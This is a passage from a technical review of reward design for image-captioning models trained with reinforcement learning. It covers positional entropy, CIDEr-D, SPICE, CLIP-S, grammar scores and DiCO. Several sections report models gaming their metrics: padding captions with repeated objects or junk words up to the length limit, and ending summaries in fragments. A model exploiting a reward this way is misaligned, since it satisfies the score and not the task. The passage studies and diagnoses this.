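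Captions differ in length, so the tenth word can be the last word of one caption and in the middle of another. Counting only from the start would mix the two, so positions have to be counted both forwards from the first word and backwards from the last. *Quantifying Semantic Emergence in Language Models* (2024) used this approach to measure a different quantity at the first three and last three tokens of sentences, on separate sets of samples.

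Truncated endings would distort the results, so it's best to exclude them or fix the model first. If the last words are spread equally over eight nouns, their entropy is 3 bits. If half the captions then break off after "a", the entropy falls to 2.5 bits, even though the model may be choosing among the nouns as freely as before.

The model's results should be compared with human references, which show how much variety is normal at each position. People don't vary every part of a sentence equally, as the captions of the man in the canoe show. COCO usually has only five references per picture, and the entropy of five words can't exceed about 2.3 bits, so the model's entropy should also be measured on sets of five samples.

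The more important comparison is with the same model before reinforcement learning, because only the change between the two can be attributed to the reward. A position can have little variety after training because it had little before. It helps to report the change both in bits and as a proportion. If the entropy falls from 3 bits to 1.5 at the end of the sentence and from 1 bit to 0.5 at the start, the end loses three times as many bits but the same proportion.

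### Inherited variety

A drop in entropy at the last word can result from a loss of variety earlier in the sentence. If a model begins its captions in several ways, each beginning leads to different endings, so the endings become less varied once the model always begins the same way.

Consider eight invented captions of one picture, and two models that result from different reinforcement learning:

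| Caption | Before | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| a man fishing on a lake | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| a man fishing on a boat | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| two people rowing on a river | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| two people rowing on a canal | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| **Entropy of the first word** | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| **Entropy of the last word** | 2 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| **Entropy of the last word, given the opening** | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
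| **Variety inherited from the opening** | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |

Both models lost one bit at the last word, going from four different last words to two. Model A still writes either "lake" or "boat" after "a man fishing on a", so its ending is as varied as before once the opening is fixed. All of its loss comes from no longer writing "two people". Model B kept both openings, and its loss comes from less variety in the last word itself. Only Model B's results support the claim that training made endings in particular less diverse.

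With a real captioner, the model's probabilities give the entropy of the next word after each sampled opening. Averaging this entropy over the samples measures how much the next word varies when the opening words are the same. Subtracting that average from the total entropy at that position leaves the variety inherited from earlier words. This split is exact when positions are counted from the start, but approximate when they are counted from the end, because captions of different lengths are grouped together there. Five human references rarely share more than their first few words, so this comparison has to rely on the model before reinforcement learning.

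Another check is to give both models the same openings from human captions and compare the entropy of their next-word distributions. Any difference must then come from the choice at that position. However, the trained model may never write some of these openings itself, in which case its behaviour after them matters little in practice.

### Published results by position

Nobody appears to have published measurements of diversity at each position in the sentence for a captioner trained on CIDEr-D. The claim that CIDEr-D leaves endings less diverse than the rest of the sentence also has no clear source and seems to be inferred from how the score treats the start and end of a sentence. The closest evidence comes from longer texts and other rewards.

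Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Long Captions Fail?*, divided detailed, multi-sentence captions into quarters. They split a human description of each picture into separate claims and had a language model check which claims each generated sentence supported or contradicted. A sentence that did neither, such as "the overall atmosphere is calm and pleasant", counted as generic. On 198 pictures, generic content from six models averaged 10% of the first quarter and 28% of the last.

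Human captions showed no such rise, but this control is weak because the researchers checked each human caption against claims taken from that same caption, so nearly every sentence was bound to match. Generic sentences could also give correct details that the reference left out, although two volunteers judged 88% of a sample from the last quarters of one model's captions to be empty filler.

Hu, Yang and colleagues then trained that model with GRPO on a reward that favoured supported claims and penalised generic final sentences. Endings became more informative, with the share of generic sentences in the last quarter falling from 41% to 33%, but their wording became slightly less varied. The share of distinct words fell from 0.71 to 0.68 and that of distinct word pairs from 0.58 to 0.55, while the overlap between sentences, measured by BLEU-4, rose from 0.19 to 0.24.

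Hu, Yang and colleagues report these three measures only for the last quarter, so it is unclear whether the ending lost more variety than the rest. The trained model's captions were also much longer, averaging 412 tokens compared with 257, and the reward was not CIDEr.

Language models can become slightly more repetitive later in a text without any reinforcement learning. *How much do language models copy from their training data?* (2021) found that GPT-2 and Transformer-XL reproduced more of their training text at later positions, by about 0.2 on a scale from 1 to 10. Other models in the study showed almost no effect. Each position was a block of 100 words, about ten times as long as a COCO caption.

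Recent work on chat models has measured variety at each step of the text. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) compares base versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 with versions tuned to follow instructions and human preferences. It uses the branching factor, which converts the entropy per token into a number of options. A branching factor of 4 means that the model has as much choice as it would among four equally likely tokens. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) reports that such tuning typically makes the branching factor two to five times smaller. At the beginning of the text, the branching factor fell by up to ten times, from 12 to 1.2.

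The branching factor also usually declines as the text goes on. A researcher who looked only at late tokens would find little variety and might attribute that to the tuning, although the largest loss was at the start. Measuring the model before reinforcement learning as well helps to avoid this mistake.

The result doesn't carry over directly to captions. The tuning often includes ordinary training on examples as well as reinforcement learning, its rewards don't count n-grams, and the tuned models received their prompts in a special chat format. Captions also have less variety to lose at the first word, which is usually an article. Still, the best recent measurement of this kind doesn't support the idea that reinforcement learning reduces variety mainly at the end.

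### Why endings might lose more variety

CIDEr-D gives the edges of a sentence less weight, so the model gets a weak signal there, but this doesn't by itself explain why its endings become monotonous. If several last words lead to the same average score, the expected update for each is zero, and the model should keep the variety it had after cross-entropy training. A weak signal alone therefore predicts that endings stay varied. It also predicts that the first word keeps more variety than the last when the scorer counts the end token, if the later words stay the same.

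Something else must remove the variety, and the reward itself is one candidate. Cross-entropy training teaches a model to use words about as often as people do, whereas a reward is highest when the model always uses the highest-scoring word. Suppose the five references for a picture end in "lake", "lake", "canoe", "water" and "trees". A model that picks these nouns in the same proportions has an entropy of 1.9 bits and matches the last noun of a randomly chosen reference 28% of the time. Always writing "lake" reduces the entropy to zero and raises the match rate to 40%. Different idf weights could make another noun score highest, but the model would still gain by using that noun every time.

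Shi and colleagues make a similar point about whole captions. CIDEr averages over the references, so it pushes every sample towards the same blend of them, and a caption close to a single reference may score lower than one made of phrases that several references share. *Towards Diverse and Accurate Image Captions via Reinforcing Determinantal Point Process* (2019) also concludes that maximising expected CIDEr can produce good captions with little diversity. Some later rewards are designed to counter this.

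This pressure affects every position, but endings may have more variety to lose. Many references share openings such as "a man", whereas the last noun often differs. The loss in bits could then be largest at the end even if the reward treated all positions alike. Stock phrases such as "in a field" or "on a table" would add to this loss. They fit many pictures, so a model can use one when the right ending is uncertain and still match a few n-grams. If this happens, the same endings should become more common across pictures as well as among captions of one picture.

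If the rarer words in English captions tend to come late, the shift towards frequent words that Honda and colleagues describe would also sharply reduce diversity at the ends of captions. To separate the effects of rarity and position, researchers could compare frequent and rare words at the same position. If rarity is the cause, unusual subjects at the start of a caption should disappear as quickly as unusual nouns at the end.

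Chance can reduce variety too. Shi and colleagues describe a loop in which a caption that receives a high reward becomes more likely, so the model samples it more often and it is rewarded again. This can happen even between equally good words. If two possible last words each have a probability of 0.5, their entropy is 1 bit, the highest possible for two words. A chance sample that moves one of them to either 0.6 or 0.4 lowers the entropy to 0.97 bits. SCST has no term that pulls the probabilities back, and a weak signal would do little to correct such random movements. Training the same model from several random seeds would reveal this effect, since each run would settle on a different ending.

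All of these causes could be part of a general sharpening unrelated to position. One way to test this is to lower the temperature of the cross-entropy model until its captions have the same overall entropy as those of the CIDEr-trained model, and then compare the two at each position. If they match throughout, reinforcement learning has reduced variety as a lower temperature would. If the CIDEr-trained model still has less variety in its last words, even when both models receive the same openings, the training has had a separate effect on endings.

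## Adding other terms to an n-gram reward

Once a check has shown what is wrong with a model's captions, a researcher can keep CIDEr-D as the reward and add a term aimed at that fault:

$$r(c) = \text{CIDEr-D}(c) + \lambda\, g(c)$$

The function $g$ measures something that CIDEr-D misses, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. SCST uses only the difference between two captions' rewards, so if $g$ is the same for every caption the model is likely to sample for a picture, the new term cancels out, however large $\lambda$ is. Training also optimises the new term, so its weaknesses can affect the captions the model learns to write.

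### Adding a measure of content

SPICE is a common choice for the extra term. A parser turns each caption into a list of objects, attributes and relations. "A red bus on a street", for example, contains two objects (bus and street), one attribute (the bus is red) and one relation (the bus is on the street). The program merges the lists from all the references and computes

$$\text{SPICE} = \frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

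where $P$ is the share of the caption's items that occur in the references and $R$ is the share of the references' items that occur in the caption. An object counts equally wherever it stands in the sentence, so SPICE has no edge effect.

*SPICE* (2016), the paper that introduced the score, warned that captioners could game it because it neglects fluency and assumes that captions are well formed. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2016) confirmed this in *Improved Image Captioning via Policy Gradient optimization of SPIDEr* when they used SPICE as the whole reward. One caption from the resulting model begins "a red double decker bus on a city street on a street" and keeps mentioning the bus and the street until it reaches 30 words, where they cut off all captions. All four of the SPICE-trained captions they print are exactly that long.

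*Is my automatic audio captioning system so bad?* (2022) describes the step in the calculation that causes this. Before computing the score, the program removes duplicates from each list. Repeating an item therefore carries no penalty, and a longer caption has more chances to include another correct one. Dos Santos and colleagues found the same weakness in a test with 15 pairs of correct and incorrect captions. SPICE scored the correct caption higher in 11 pairs, more than any other metric did, but it failed when the incorrect caption repeated words.

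Liu, Zhu and colleagues added CIDEr-D to SPICE with equal weight because CIDEr-D penalises repetition and excess length, and called the mixture SPIDEr. They asked people to rate captions for 492 pictures. The raters judged 38% of the captions from a model trained with cross-entropy to be at least "okay". The model trained on SPIDEr did 4 percentage points better than one trained on a mixture of BLEU, CIDEr, METEOR and ROUGE, even though the second model had higher scores on all four. The difference is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.014), but the raters judged 87% of human captions to be at least "okay", so both models were still far behind people.

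The raters saw no captions from a model trained on CIDEr alone, so the test doesn't show that SPICE helped. The improvement could have come from dropping BLEU, METEOR and ROUGE.

Equal weights also don't give the two scores equal influence. *CoNeTTE* (2023) points out that CIDEr-D runs from 0 to 10 and SPICE from 0 to 1. If naming another correct object raises SPICE by 0.05, that equals 5 points on the scale papers use for CIDEr. Changing a middle word to a wrong one, in a caption that otherwise matches one of its five references, lowers CIDEr-D by 63 points on that scale. When Li and colleagues added SPICE to a CIDEr reward, SPICE rose only from 21.0 to 21.3, and CIDEr fell from 120.9 to 120.4. Adding SPICE also makes training longer, because SPICE is very slow to compute, as *Context-Aware Visual Policy Network for Fine-Grained Image Captioning* (2019) notes.

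Li and colleagues expected SPICE to discourage truncated endings, since "with a" would leave an unmatched relation in the caption's list. The effect seems too weak, because the bathroom caption that broke off after "a sink and a" came from a model whose reward already included SPICE. A team that adds SPICE should still count the end token.

### Adding supervision from human text

Another option is to keep some cross-entropy training during reinforcement learning. Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, did this for summaries of news articles, using ROUGE-L as the reward:

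$$L = \gamma\, L_{\text{reward}} + (1-\gamma)\, L_{\text{cross-entropy}}, \qquad \gamma = 0.9984.$$

Five people rated each summary of 100 test articles from 1 to 10, without knowing which model had written it:

| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

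The model with the highest ROUGE scores wrote the least readable summaries. Their most common fault was short, truncated sentences towards the end. One summary opens with two good sentences but ends with "To lead 2,000 laps. . In. . . And. .". It still had a ROUGE-1 score of 50.00, while the mixed model's summary of the same article scored 44.00. When Paulus and colleagues used ROUGE-2 as the reward, summaries almost always ran to the maximum length and often broke off abruptly.

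These are the clearest human ratings of damage from an n-gram reward, and the damage was worst near the end. But decoding may have caused some of it. At test time, Paulus and colleagues prevented every model from repeating any three-word sequence. They did not apply this rule in training, so it may have forced the reward-trained model into phrases it would otherwise have avoided.

Unlike SPICE, cross-entropy gives each word its own target. When a human-written text has a noun after "with a", the cross-entropy term makes that noun more likely and stopping there less likely. The term therefore affects how sentences end, but it gives endings the same weight as every other position.

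The tiny weight on cross-entropy is misleading, because the best weight depends on the scale of the reward, as it did in Wang and Chan's mixtures of cross-entropy and CIDEr. Multiplying a reward by ten would change the best $\gamma$, so the value of $\gamma$ alone is weak evidence of the reward's quality. *Answers Unite!* (2019) nonetheless takes the high $\gamma$ as a sign of ROUGE's shortcomings, and reports a better model and a lower $\gamma$ with a more sensible reward.

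Li and colleagues argue that adding the two losses produces a compromise that suits neither. Their alternative is meta-learning, which looks for parameters from which one further step would do well on each task. It first takes a separate trial step for each loss, then updates the original parameters using the losses at the two trial points:

$$\theta_i' = \theta - \alpha\nabla L_i(\theta), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \beta\nabla\big(\lambda L_1(\theta_1') + L_2(\theta_2')\big)$$

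$L_2$ is the reward loss, which uses CIDEr plus SPICE as the reward. $\lambda$ is 0.1. The supervised loss $L_1$ compares the model with a frozen copy. It raises the probability of a human caption given its own picture and lowers the caption's probability given a different picture.

This method scored 121.0 on CIDEr, against 119.3 for simply adding the losses and 120.4 for the reward alone. The gains were larger in a retrieval test, which checks whether a caption identifies its picture. The right picture came first for 56.9% of the captions, compared with 42.6% when the losses were simply added and 38.9% with the reward alone.

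The retrieval result is weaker evidence than it looks, because Li and colleagues ranked the pictures by the captioner's own probabilities, which $L_1$ trains to separate matching pictures from others. A captioner could therefore do better on this test without writing more specific captions. The argument about compromise is also doubtful, since the final update still adds two gradients, even though they are computed at different points. Li and colleagues don't report how many truncated endings remained. The extra trial steps also add computation to training.

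### Penalising repetition

Repetition is a greater problem in paragraphs than in single-sentence captions. *Training for Diversity in Image Paragraph Captioning* (Melas-Kyriazi, Han and Rush, 2018) counted how often three-word runs recurred within a paragraph. Human paragraphs had 0.62 repeats on average, while those from a model trained with cross-entropy had 25.9. One of the model's paragraphs contained "The man is wearing a black shirt and black pants" seven times.

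Their remedy changes the choice of words and leaves the reward alone. Before picking a word, the decoder lowers its logit $o_w$:

$$o_w \rightarrow o_w - \alpha k_w$$

where $k_w$ is the number of times the paragraph already contains the three-word run that $w$ would complete. They applied the penalty at test time and to the greedy paragraph that serves as the SCST baseline. The CIDEr scores were:

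| Training | No penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 12.9 | 22.7 |
| SCST | 13.8 | 30.6 |

The best earlier system scored 16.9, but it had a different architecture, so comparisons within the table are fairer. Melas-Kyriazi and colleagues say SCST needs a strong baseline and the penalty provides one. But a better baseline can only reduce the noise in the updates. The table doesn't include a model trained with ordinary SCST and decoded with the penalty, which would show how much of the gain came from decoding alone.

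The penalty affects late words most, because the number of earlier three-word sequences a word could repeat grows with the text. It hardly matters in a ten-word caption, which rarely repeats a three-word sequence. A very strong penalty also prevents legitimate repetition, and a moderate one ($\alpha = 2$) scored slightly better in validation than a nearly absolute ban, 31.4 against 30.6. *Hybrid Reinforced Medical Report Generation with M-Linear Attention and Repetition Penalty* (2022) argues that a weight picked by hand for one dataset may not suit another. Reinforcement learning also brought back some repetition, since paragraphs generated with the penalty averaged 3.70 repeats after SCST and 0.67 after cross-entropy training.

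*Towards Diverse Paragraph Captioning for Untrimmed Videos* (2021) changes the reward by adding a bonus for rare n-grams, which have high idf weights. Meaningless phrases are also rare, so the bonus alone would encourage nonsense. The method therefore combines it with CIDEr to keep the text relevant.

### Rewarding a varied set of captions

Avoiding repetition within a text doesn't stop a model from writing the same text every time. To address that, the reward has to compare several captions of one picture. *Towards Diverse and Accurate Image Captions via Reinforcing Determinantal Point Process*, also by Wang and Chan, builds a matrix for each set of samples with the entries

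$$L_{ij} = q_i\, s_{ij}\, q_j,$$

where $q_i$ is the CIDEr score of caption $i$ and $s_{ij}$ is the CIDEr similarity of captions $i$ and $j$. Training tries to increase the matrix's determinant. For two captions, the determinant is $q_1^2 q_2^2(1-s^2)$, which is large when both captions score well and differ from each other, and zero when they are identical.

The program estimates the update from the signs in the inverse matrix. With two captions that score $q_1$ and $q_2$ and have similarity $s$, the first caption's credit is $q_1^2 - s\,q_1q_2$, leaving out the probabilities that also weight the update. If the captions are identical and both score 1.2, each gets zero. If the first scores only 1.0 but its similarity to the second is 0.3, it gets 0.64. The model can therefore get more credit for a less accurate caption if the wording is different enough.

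Compared with SCST, training on sets of two raised Self-CIDEr diversity from about 0.2 to about 0.4 and slightly improved accuracy. Larger sets gave more variety, but the CIDEr score of a single caption from beam search fell from 122.2 with sets of two to 112.4 with sets of seven. A user who can pick from many captions may still prefer the larger sets, because the best of 20 samples scored 170.0 on average after training on sets of five, compared with 156.3 after training on sets of two.

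Some of the added variety is false. People described one picture as children playing in a street or on a sidewalk. After training on pairs, the model repeatedly described a man with a kite or frisbee in a street. After training on sets of six, it also wrote "a man is standing in the water with a kite" and described other men on a beach.

The determinantal reward applies to whole captions, but it inherits CIDEr's unequal treatment of positions, so it encourages variety in the middle of a sentence more than at its end. With equal weights, two ten-word captions that both score 1.2 each get a credit of 0.46 if they differ only in a middle word (similarity 0.68), but only 0.17 if they differ only in the last word (similarity 0.88).

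### Rewarding the best-matching reference

Shi and colleagues change how the score combines the references. Instead of averaging over all of them, their max-CIDEr uses only the reference that matches best:

$$\text{max-CIDEr}(c) = \max_j \frac14\sum_{n=1}^{4}\cos\big(g^n(c),\, g^n(s_j)\big)$$

Suppose a picture has two references, A and B, with a similarity of 0.2 to each other, and the model can copy either one or write a blend:

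| Caption | Similarity to A | Similarity to B | Average | Best match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of A | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Copy of B | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Blend | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Averaging gives the blend of A and B a higher reward than any other caption, so a model that alternates between A and B can increase its reward by producing the blend instead. Using only the best match gives A and B the same reward, so the model would gain nothing by dropping either.

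Max-CIDEr has no term for position, but it also removes the pressure towards one ending when the references end differently. For example, five ten-word references might be identical except for the last noun, which is "lake" in two of them and "canoe", "water" and "trees" in the others. With equal weights and no end token, the average score is 9.28 for a caption ending in "lake" and 9.04 for one ending in any of the other three nouns. The best-match score is 10 for all four.

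Equal rewards don't restore variety that a model has already lost, and chance can still favour one of two equally good captions. Shi and colleagues therefore also changed the source of the samples. For a tenth of the pictures, they sampled the caption from a frozen copy of the cross-entropy model and scored it by max-CIDEr. They used ordinary SCST for the rest. The update weights each frozen-model sample by its probability under the current model divided by its probability under the frozen one. On average, this cancels the effect of using a different sampler, so the frozen copy changes which captions appear in training but not the training objective.

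They measured both changes by sampling captions and averaging their scores, with Self-CIDEr multiplied by 100:

| Captions | CIDEr | Self-CIDEr |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 111.9 | 16.0 |
| With max-CIDEr | 111.4 | 20.7 |
| With samples from the frozen model | 107.2 | 30.6 |
| With both | 89.9 | 69.3 |
| Human | 84.5 | 88.8 |

Neither change has much effect alone. Together they bring the captions close to the human scores but lower CIDEr by 22 points. Shi and colleagues also tested stopping ordinary training early, and found a worse balance of accuracy and diversity at every stage. However, they did not ask people to rate the captions. Their "correlation with human performance" compares the automatic scores of the model's captions with those of human captions.

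A model can also get the full reward for copying one bad reference. Liu, Zhu and colleagues' raters called 13% of human COCO captions bad. If these were spread randomly, about half of all pictures with five references would have at least one bad caption. Averaging over the references gives some protection, because the others don't support the error.

### Separating similar pictures

Different captions for one picture can all be generic. "A living room with a couch and a table" fits thousands of photographs, and rewording it doesn't make it more specific. In *Compare and Reweight*, Wang, Xu and colleagues use CIDErBtw to measure how generic a caption is. CIDErBtw is the average CIDEr similarity between the caption and the references of five similar pictures, which they find with a retrieval program. A low value means the caption is distinctive.

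They use the measure in two ways. One gives more weight to the more distinctive references of each picture, and the other subtracts the generated caption's own CIDErBtw from the reward:

$$R(c) = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\text{CIDEr}(c,s_i) - 0.4\,\text{CIDErBtw}(c), \qquad w_i = 1.5 - \alpha_w\frac{v_i}{\max_j v_j}$$

where $v_i$ is the CIDErBtw of reference $s_i$ and $\alpha_w$ lies between 0.25 and 1.25. On a Transformer, weighting the references raised CIDEr from 125.1 to 128.1, and the share of captions that retrieved the right picture rose from 23.4% to 24.5%. Adding the subtraction raised this share to 26.5% and lowered CIDEr slightly, to 127.8.

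Participants saw a caption and two similar pictures and picked the one it described. With weighted references, the share of correct answers rose from 75.2% to 79.6% for the Transformer and from 68.7% to 74.3% for Up-Down, where chance would give 50%. Participants also more often judged the new captions more accurate. However, one new caption described a train as "under a bridge" when there was no bridge over it, and false details like this can also make a caption distinctive.

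The reward applies to the whole sentence, but several of the details in the printed examples come at the end, such as "at night" and "in a forest". Subtracting the similarity to the references of similar pictures should also reduce what a caption gains from a truncated ending, because "with a" matches those references too. At a weight of 0.4, the subtraction would cancel the gain only if the fragment raised the similarity to those references 2.5 times as much as it raised the similarity to the picture's own references. Wang, Xu and colleagues don't report the share of truncated captions.

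### Weighting positions explicitly

Giving each position its own weight would address the edge effect more directly. Each word's credit in the SCST update could be multiplied by ten divided by the number of n-grams that contain the word. Without an end token, this would give weights of 2.5 at both ends and 1 in the middle.

This would not make the training signal clearer, because the advantage contains noise from the whole caption and the weight multiplies signal and noise alike. The model would take larger steps at the edges, but it would need as many samples as before to tell a good last word from a bad one. Credit based on completions, as in Gao and colleagues' method, addresses the noise.

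Changing the score would be more useful. Counting three different end symbols instead of one would put the last word in ten n-grams. A wrong last word would then lower the score by 2.3 points, as much as a wrong middle word. This should make endings more accurate but less varied. In the lake example, the advantage of "lake" over "canoe" would grow from 0.24 points to 0.46, so training would favour the most common noun more strongly. A team that wants varied endings would need to change how the score combines references before giving the last word more weight.

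A model could also exploit position weights. If positions are counted from the end of the generated caption, it could put a phrase that usually matches, such as "on a table", where the weight is high. Short captions also have a larger share of edge words. With the weights above, the average weight per word is 1.58 in a seven-word caption and 1.41 in a ten-word one, so short captions that score above average would be reinforced more strongly per word. Taking the positions from the reference would avoid this, but the model could then put the reference's last phrase anywhere in the sentence and still get the extra weight.

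Nobody appears to have tested explicit position weights with CIDEr-D. The closest method in captioning is MIXER, which trains the start of a sentence with cross-entropy and the end with the reward. Liu, Zhu and colleagues found MIXER unstable and very sensitive to its schedule. They needed ten runs with different settings to get their best result with it, while their own method, which estimates each word's value from sampled completions, gave similar results every time. *Discourse-Aware Neural Rewards for Coherent Text Generation* (2018) also assigns credit locally, but in longer texts, by rewarding each sentence only for its own quality.

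*When Are Teacher Tokens Reliable?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested weights that rise through a language model's answer. The method trains a model on its own solutions to mathematics problems, and the teacher is the same model with the correct answer in its prompt. The weights raised average accuracy by 1.0 and 1.1 percentage points on two sets of competition problems and made no difference on an easier set. They were chosen because the teacher's advice seemed less reliable early in a solution, a finding that rests on only eight unreliable positions among 279. That reason is unrelated to counting n-grams, so the result lends little support to position weights in a captioning reward.

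### Choosing a repair

| Symptom | Repair to try | Where it acts | What to check afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captions stop in mid-phrase | Count the end token in the reward and the idf weights | The ending | Share of captions that end in a function word |
| Text scores well but reads badly | Mix in cross-entropy training | Every word equally | Readability ratings, since the n-gram score may fall |
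| Objects or relations are missing or wrong | Add SPICE | Whole caption | Repetition and truncated endings |
| Paragraphs repeat themselves | Penalise repeated three-word runs during decoding | Mainly later words | Loss of legitimate repetition |
| One picture always gets the same caption | Determinantal reward, or max-CIDEr with samples from a frozen model | Whole caption | False details and copied errors |
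| Similar pictures get the same caption | Weight distinctive references and subtract CIDErBtw | Whole caption | Invented details |
| Only the last words lack variety | No tested repair; max-CIDEr is the most plausible | Whole caption | Entropy by position, compared with the model before reinforcement learning |

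## Replacing n-gram matching with a learned score

Most of these repairs still compare captions with human-written references, so mentioning a detail that is in the picture but in none of the references lowers the score. A neural network trained on pictures and text can instead compare the caption with the picture. This score doesn't count n-grams, so it has no built-in edge effect. Training on it can still damage captions, and much of the damage is at the end of the caption.

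### Scoring a caption against the picture

The usual choice is CLIP, a pair of networks trained on 400 million pictures with accompanying text. One network turns a picture into a vector and the other does the same for a text. Training makes the vectors of matching pairs point in similar directions. Cho, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward*, used this similarity as the reward:

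$$\text{CLIP-S}(I,c) = 2.5\,\max\big(\cos(f_I(I),\, f_T(c)),\, 0\big)$$

Here $f_I$ and $f_T$ are the two networks, $I$ is the picture and $c$ is the caption. The researchers first trained a captioner with cross-entropy, then used a version of SCST that compares a caption from beam search with the greedy one. The table gives results for several rewards. "Picture found" again means a retrieval program ranked the right picture first. "Background words" is the average share of words from people's descriptions of the background that also appeared in the caption.

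| Reward | CIDEr | CLIP-S | Picture found | Background words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (cross-entropy only) | 110.3 | 0.758 | 21.8% | 11.6% |
| CIDEr | 124.9 | 0.759 | 20.9% | 13.1% |
| CIDEr plus CLIP-S | 124.6 | 0.772 | 24.4% | 13.0% |
| CLIP-S | 11.2 | 0.860 | 42.5% | 20.8% |
| CLIP-S plus grammar | 71.0 | 0.793 | 35.8% | 21.8% |

With CLIP-S alone, the captions identified their pictures more often than human captions did (29.5%). The retrieval program is also a CLIP model, and captions that score well with one CLIP model probably score well with another, so this result is less impressive than it sounds. The background measure has no penalty for extra words, and the printed code counts "car" as present in a caption that contains "carpet".

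The captions themselves are poor. One describes rows of parked planes and ends "outside a terminal window motion position area motionn". The paper's appendix prints seven from this model, and all end in irrelevant words such as "motion", "stance" or "position". Each is exactly 20 words long, while the CIDEr-trained model's captions for the same pictures have 9 to 11. The model apparently kept writing until it reached a length limit, as the SPICE-trained model of Liu, Zhu and colleagues did at 30 words.

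CLIP-S does not directly penalize longer captions. The junk words probably collect at the end because earlier words still have to fit into a sentence. Once the sentence is complete, the model can add any word that raises the similarity slightly.

### Adding a score for grammar

To stop this, Cho and colleagues trained CLIP's text encoder to also recognise bad grammar. They damaged human captions by repeating, removing, inserting, replacing or shuffling words, and trained a small added network to estimate the probability $g(c)$ that a caption was undamaged. The new reward was $\text{CLIP-S} + 2g(c)$, which needs no reference captions while the captioner trains, although the grammar network learned from them.

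The grammar term adds 2 to the reward when a caption goes from certainly damaged to certainly undamaged, which is about thirty times the difference in CLIP-S between the two CLIP-trained models in the table. It removed the strings of junk words, and CIDEr rose from 11.2 to 71.0. But a grammar score can't check whether a caption makes sense, and the new captions include "a person walking on a bike".

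The damaged examples don't cover all positions equally. In the printed code, an inserted word always lands before the last word of the caption. The code removes words in one case out of five, and for a ten-word caption only about a ninth of those removals take out the ending. So only about 2% of the damaged captions would resemble a truncated ending. Anyone who uses this method against truncated endings such as "with a" should add more examples of them.

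Cho and colleagues asked people to compare captions for 50 pictures, with ten people judging each criterion. Overall, people preferred the caption from the model trained with a CLIP-and-grammar reward 51.0% of the time and the one from the CIDEr-trained model 30.8% of the time. The result against the model trained only with cross-entropy was closer, at 49.0% to 41.8%, and the two were level on relations between objects. The study therefore provides clear evidence that people preferred the CLIP-and-grammar captions to the CIDEr-trained ones, but weaker evidence that a CLIP reward improves on training without a reward.

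Audio captioning uses a similar safeguard in evaluation. Zhou and colleagues proposed a penalty for detected language errors as part of FENSE, a score that compares whole sentences through their vectors. SPIDEr-FL applies such a penalty to SPIDEr, dividing the score by ten when an error is detected. The DCASE challenge, a yearly competition in audio analysis, adopted SPIDEr-FL, though it isn't clear whether fragments from systems trained on SPIDEr prompted this. As a reward, SPIDEr-FL would be stricter than a score with an added grammar term, because better content could offset a detected error only by raising the SPIDEr score tenfold.

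### Training on which caption is better

Moratelli, Caffagni and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Image Captioning Training Paradigm via Direct CLIP-based Optimization*, kept the CLIP-type score but replaced SCST with a method called DiCO. The captioner writes five captions with beam search, and training makes the highest-scoring caption more probable relative to the other four.

The derivation starts from a familiar goal, which is to maximise the reward minus $\beta$ times a measure of how far the model has moved from a frozen copy $f_*$. The model $f$ that achieves this satisfies

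$$r(c, I) = \beta \log\frac{f(c \mid I)}{f_*(c \mid I)} + \text{a constant for each picture}.$$

The constant cancels when the captions describe the same picture, so the captioner's own probabilities can stand in for the reward. For a winner $w$ and losers $l_1$ to $l_4$, DiCO minimises

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{f_\theta(w)}{f_*(w)} - \beta\sum_{i=1}^{4}\gamma_i \log\frac{f_\theta(l_i)}{f_*(l_i)}\right),$$

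where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The weights $\gamma_i$ add up to 1 and are larger for losers with lower scores. At the paper's setting, a loser that scores 0.01 lower than another gets about twenty times its weight, so training mostly contrasts the best caption with the worst.

The gradient weakens as the model moves away from the frozen copy, whereas SCST has no mechanism that does this. With $\beta = 0.2$, the factor scaling the gradient starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.12 once the winner's probability relative to the losers has grown by a factor of about 22,000.

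The table compares both methods on the same captioner. PAC-S is the same type of score as CLIP-S. The grammar column uses the classifier from Cho and colleagues.

| Training | CIDEr | Judged grammatical | Picture found |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCST on CLIP-S | 1.1 | 2.6% | 43.3% |
| SCST on PAC-S | 51.1 | 72.6% | 46.7% |
| DiCO on CLIP-S | 82.6 | 95.4% | 46.5% |
| DiCO on PAC-S | 89.1 | 94.3% | 50.9% |

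People compared captions for pictures from a set of 1,000. With each tie counted as half a win, DiCO's captions beat those from Cho and colleagues' grammar model 58.7% of the time on helpfulness and 63.3% on correctness. Against SCST with PAC-S as the reward, they won 55.4% of the time on helpfulness and 59.4% on correctness.

DiCO can also use CIDEr as its score. It then reached a CIDEr of 144.2, compared with 143.3 for SCST, and raised SPICE from 23.2 to 24.4. A team that wants to keep an n-gram reward could still try DiCO, though the gain in CIDEr is small.

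DiCO affects positions unequally. If all five captions begin with the same words, those words cancel in the loss because the weights add up to 1. The direct training signal starts only where the captions diverge, as it does with group baselines in SCST. The highest-scoring caption gets the same total weight whether it leads by a little or a lot, so when five captions differ only in the last noun, a meaningless difference in score can push the model towards one noun.

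### Learning a reward for each word

CLIP-S and PAC-S still give one number for the whole caption. Li and Chen (2020), in *Learning Compact Reward for Image Captioning*, trained a second network, the discriminator, to tell each word of a human caption from the captioner's own words. For a word $w_t$ to which the captioner gives probability $\pi(w_t)$, the discriminator's estimate that a person wrote it is

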